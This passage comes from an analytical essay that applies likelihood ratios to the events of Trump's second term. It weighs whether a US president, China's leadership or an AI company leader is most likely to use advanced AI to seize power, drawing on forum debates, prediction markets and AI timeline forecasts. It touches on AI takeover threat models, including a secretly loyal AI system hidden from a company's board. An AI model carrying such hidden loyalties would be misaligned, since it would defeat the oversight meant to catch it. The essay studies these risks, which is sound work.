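A ratio of 3 or 4 implies that the events would have been fairly unlikely under a president who would not go on to seize power. If they instead had a 70% chance under such a president and a 95% chance under one who would seize power, the ratio is 95 ÷ 70, or 1.36, and the president's probability reaches only about 4%. The 70% is plausible if a president who only wanted to cut spending, control the agencies and beat China in AI would have done most of the same things.

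People on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, argued over this kind of reasoning after the 2024 election. In *Averting autocracy in the United States of America*, Michael_2358 (2024) asked what readers could do to stop the country sliding towards authoritarian government. One commenter wrote that, two months earlier, people would have called it hyperbole to predict Trump's nominations for senior posts, and asked a second commenter whether the nominations had changed their view. The second disliked some of the choices but called them "around expectation" and saw nothing extreme enough to justify thinking totalitarianism more likely. A third said that Trump was doing what anyone who wanted more authoritarian rule would do.

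The third commenter's point doesn't justify a large update, because a president with ordinary motives might also appoint loyalists. The remark about hyperbole is more relevant, since it suggests that few people expected these nominations.

The post dates from 20 November 2024, two months before the inauguration, so it predates the order that created DOGE and the dismissals of officials in Trump's second term. The commenter who declined to update was judging only the nominations, so the exchange doesn't show what they thought of the events of 2025. It also wasn't about AI.

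People who expected the events have little or no reason to change their rankings, whether they thought any president with Trump's programme would have caused them or already thought Trump was likely to seize power. But people who already thought he was likely to seize power should have ranked the president high from the start.

People also tend to remember their expectations as more accurate than they were, so predictions written down at the time are more useful. In another forum discussion a few weeks after the inauguration, a sceptic predicted that Trump would not seriously harass former officials, openly defy a court order or interfere with free elections. The first prediction looks doubtful, since the White House later directed agencies to target prominent critics. The second is arguable, because the administration ignored some rulings but had not, by August 2026, told federal law enforcement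 to disregard one. The midterms gave some support to the third. Someone who shared all three expectations in early 2025 has more reason to change their mind about the treatment of critics than about elections.

Bets could also show what people expected, but the commenters in the November discussion struggled to agree on one. One person offered to bet at 90 to 10 that the next election would be relatively free and fair. A critic replied that even a 5% chance of a rigged election would be alarming. The critic also expected the next election to be fair, but thought Trump would make a later one easier to rig. Someone objected that nobody could prove this prediction wrong, and another suggested betting on V-Dem's scores instead.

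Prediction markets have a similar problem. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, another EA Forum post, used market prices as evidence of the danger. A commenter pointed out that markets misprice unlikely events that are years away. For example, suppose a share costs 96 cents and pays a dollar if American democracy survives the next four years. Even if survival is certain, buyers earn only about 1% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Few people will bother to buy, so the price can keep implying a 4% risk even if nobody thinks the risk is that high. The commenter added that many of these markets depend on their creator's judgement of whether democracy has ended.

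### The case for a large update

One argument for moving domestic actors up a long way is that Trump has shown what he is willing to do. In 2024, observers had to guess whether a president would override privacy safeguards or punish a company for refusing the military's terms, but now they can look at what he did. But Trump had already tried to overturn the 2020 election, which was more extreme than most of what happened in 2025. Anyone who took that into account in 2024 had strong evidence about his motives.

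Some participants in the November 2024 discussion thought the important difference between Trump's two terms would be the people around him. Officials had resisted his illegal requests in the first term, and he was now choosing loyalists. If so, the second term provides more new information about opportunity than about motive.

Weaker checks are a second reason to update, because they make a seizure of power easier as well as helping an observer judge whether the president was dangerous all along. An observer can account for this by estimating the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that it would succeed. The starting figure of 3% could come from a 15% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding. If the events raise these to 25% and 30%, the president's overall chance becomes 7.5%, the same as applying a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. To match China's figure, the president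 would need about a 30% chance of trying and a 33% chance of succeeding. An observer who ranks the president first therefore has to believe that both chances rose a great deal.

Experts disagree about how far the checks weakened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by December 2025 some analysts thought the US had already become a "competitive authoritarian" country, where elections continue but the government has an unfair advantage. Others thought its institutions were under serious pressure but largely intact. *How To Safeguard Democracy*, a later EA Forum post, took a middle position. It classified the US in February 2026, like Brazil, as a democracy that was backsliding but had not changed its system of government, and Hungary as a democracy that had broken down. These disagreements are large enough that one careful observer could arrive at a ratio near 1.5 and another at a ratio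 near 4.

The third argument is that future presidents inherit precedents. They will have the removal power that the Supreme Court recognised in *Slaughter* and, unless courts or Congress intervene, the enlarged SAVE system. The Social Cyber and Tech Academy (2026) warned in a workshop paper that a government's intentions can change faster than anyone can dismantle what it has built. This is a good reason to care about data systems even if the officials who built them only wanted to find fraud. But future presidents also inherit Trump's defeats. They cannot use the emergency powers act for tariffs, and governors who object to a National Guard deployment can cite the 2025 rulings.

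### The case for a small update

DOGE used little advanced AI, so its record is only indirect evidence about a president who could replace officials with advanced AI. But AI may not have to be very advanced to be dangerous where few checks on power remain. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, which compares 27 countries, assumes that basic AI poses risks under authoritarian governments that it would not pose in a democracy. If that is right, weakening the checks on a president also reduces how capable AI needs to be to pose those risks. The comparison doesn't test this assumption, which was built into the scoring after a conversation with a colleague about a separate project.

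Courts and voters also still restrain the president, and an observer who updates on bad news should update on good news in the same way. Suppose a heavy midterm defeat had a 50% chance of happening if a seizure of power was coming and a 90% chance otherwise. Multiplying its likelihood ratio of 0.56 by the ratio of 3 for the events of 2025 gives about 1.7, which puts the president's probability at about 5% instead of 8.5%.

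The midterms should not cancel the earlier update completely, because leaders can recover from serious defeats. In his AXRP interview, Davidson's main example of a completed executive coup was Venezuela, where opponents briefly jailed the head of state before he won re-election and became an autocrat. Davidson described such reversals as typical of executive coups, so an observer in the middle of one would see some checks hold.

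Recent and familiar events can also get too much weight. Most people whose rankings matter here read American news every day and learn much less about China. The forum sceptic of early 2025 thought journalists made ordinary conduct by Trump look extraordinary. If alarming coverage would have appeared whatever Trump did, it is almost no evidence that his conduct was extraordinary, and an observer should rely instead on sources such as the government's corrections in the Social Security case.

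The observer should also update on events outside the United States in the same year. If China's progress in AI and its use of AI for censorship justified a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability assigned to its leadership would rise from 10% to about 14%. The president would then need a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to reach the same probability.

### When advanced AI arrives

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so evidence about his character is most relevant if AI that could replace officials and soldiers exists by then. Evidence about legal and practical changes to the presidency stays relevant for as long as those changes last.

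Suppose the events triple the odds for Trump but don't change the odds for later presidents. If there is a 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives before his term ends, the chance that a US president seizes power is about 4.6% (30% × 8.5% + 70% × 3%), slightly above the lab leader's. If the chance of such early AI is only 10%, the result is about 3.5%, and the lab leader stays ahead. But if the events triple the odds for every president, the figure is 8.5% whenever the AI arrives. Rozenshtein's argument about the office could therefore justify a more lasting change than evidence about Trump alone.

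Forecasts place AI milestones close enough to the end of Trump's term for small revisions to matter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the "automated coder" milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The change moved his estimate from the next president's term into Trump's.

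A simple calculation in the AI Futures Project's next update shows how uncertain such dates are. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as productive as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He expected this gain to double every five months, and set the automated coder milestone at 20 times normal productivity, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the milestone in the first half of 2028. If each doubling took eight months instead, it would arrive around the middle of 2029, under another president.

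Other evidence in the update pointed to similar dates. AI progress had been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. That pace implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied early 2028. But these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors gave an automated coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, a year after Trump leaves office.

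Even if AI automated coding, companies would still have to design and build military robots, and the armed forces would have to buy and trust them. The narrow systems that Rozenshtein described, such as one that scores asylum applications, could work within Trump's current term. Evidence about Trump is therefore more relevant to AI that strengthens his control of federal agencies than to a coup with robot soldiers, which a successor is more likely to have the means to attempt.

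### Why the strands overlap

DOGE's access to data, the claims of presidential control and the ties with technology companies count as three separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. This means that knowing about one would not make the others any less surprising, whether or not a seizure of power was coming. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios would give 8 and raise the president's probability from 3% to about 20%.

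The events were not independent. The same president gave the orders, and much of what he did followed from one aim, control of the executive branch. A president who sends a White House team into every agency is also likely to claim the right to dismiss officials who obstruct it. Musk was part of both DOGE and the company ties. An observer who already knew about DOGE should therefore have been less surprised by the other events. If DOGE had a likelihood ratio of 2, the dismissals might add a factor of only 1.2 and the company ties 1.1. The combined ratio would be about 2.6, which raises the estimate for the president to about 7.5%.

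The experts who lowered the US democracy score in 2025 were reacting largely to these events, so treating their ratings as a fourth strand of evidence would count the same evidence twice.

The strands can also strengthen each other. Federal data is more useful to a president who can dismiss officials who refuse to misuse it, and more useful still if a company supplies AI to do their work. Together, the strands could therefore raise the chance of a successful seizure by more than they would separately. An observer can account for both effects by estimating one ratio for the whole set of events, as in the earlier examples.

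### Lab leaders can move in either direction

Rose Hadshar observed in *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* that among people who worry mainly about deliberate power grabs, some most fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. The events of 2025 and 2026 can support either view, because closer ties with government give companies influence but also expose them to control.

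Some of the evidence supports ranking lab leaders higher. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen is a critic of the arrangement, but if his description is accurate, the commitment made outside checks on lab leaders less likely. A secretly loyal AI system would be easier to hide from a company's own board than from an independent inspector.

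Other evidence lowers the ranking of company leaders. The government's order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, showed that officials could stop a leading company from selling its main product. A forecast from Forethought's newsletter treats this power to stop companies as the main obstacle to a company coup. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that depend on a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These numbers are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model that also relies on gut estimates.

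The two most likely routes to concentrated power in this forecast are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Closer ties between the government and AI companies could make such an alliance more likely, even if they made it harder for a company to act alone.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to keep lab leaders high in the rankings whatever happens in Washington. The top companies' models are now so similar that customers can switch between them. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, one company could pull far ahead while every country's military was coming to depend on AI. A government that could block a company's product in 2026 might then need that company to defend itself. Davidson saw the government and the companies as alternatives. He told AXRP that the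 government could use its monopoly on force to gain a lot of control over advanced AI, and that if it didn't, power would stay concentrated in the companies.

An observer who thinks the June order showed that governments can restrain AI companies might apply a ratio of 0.7 to lab leaders. This would lower their chance from 4% to 2.8% and move the president into second place, even if the president's own chance stayed the same. An observer who gives more weight to self-regulation and the spread of company models through government might use 1.5. Lab leaders would then rise to about 6% and stay ahead of the president, even if the president's chance rose to 4%.
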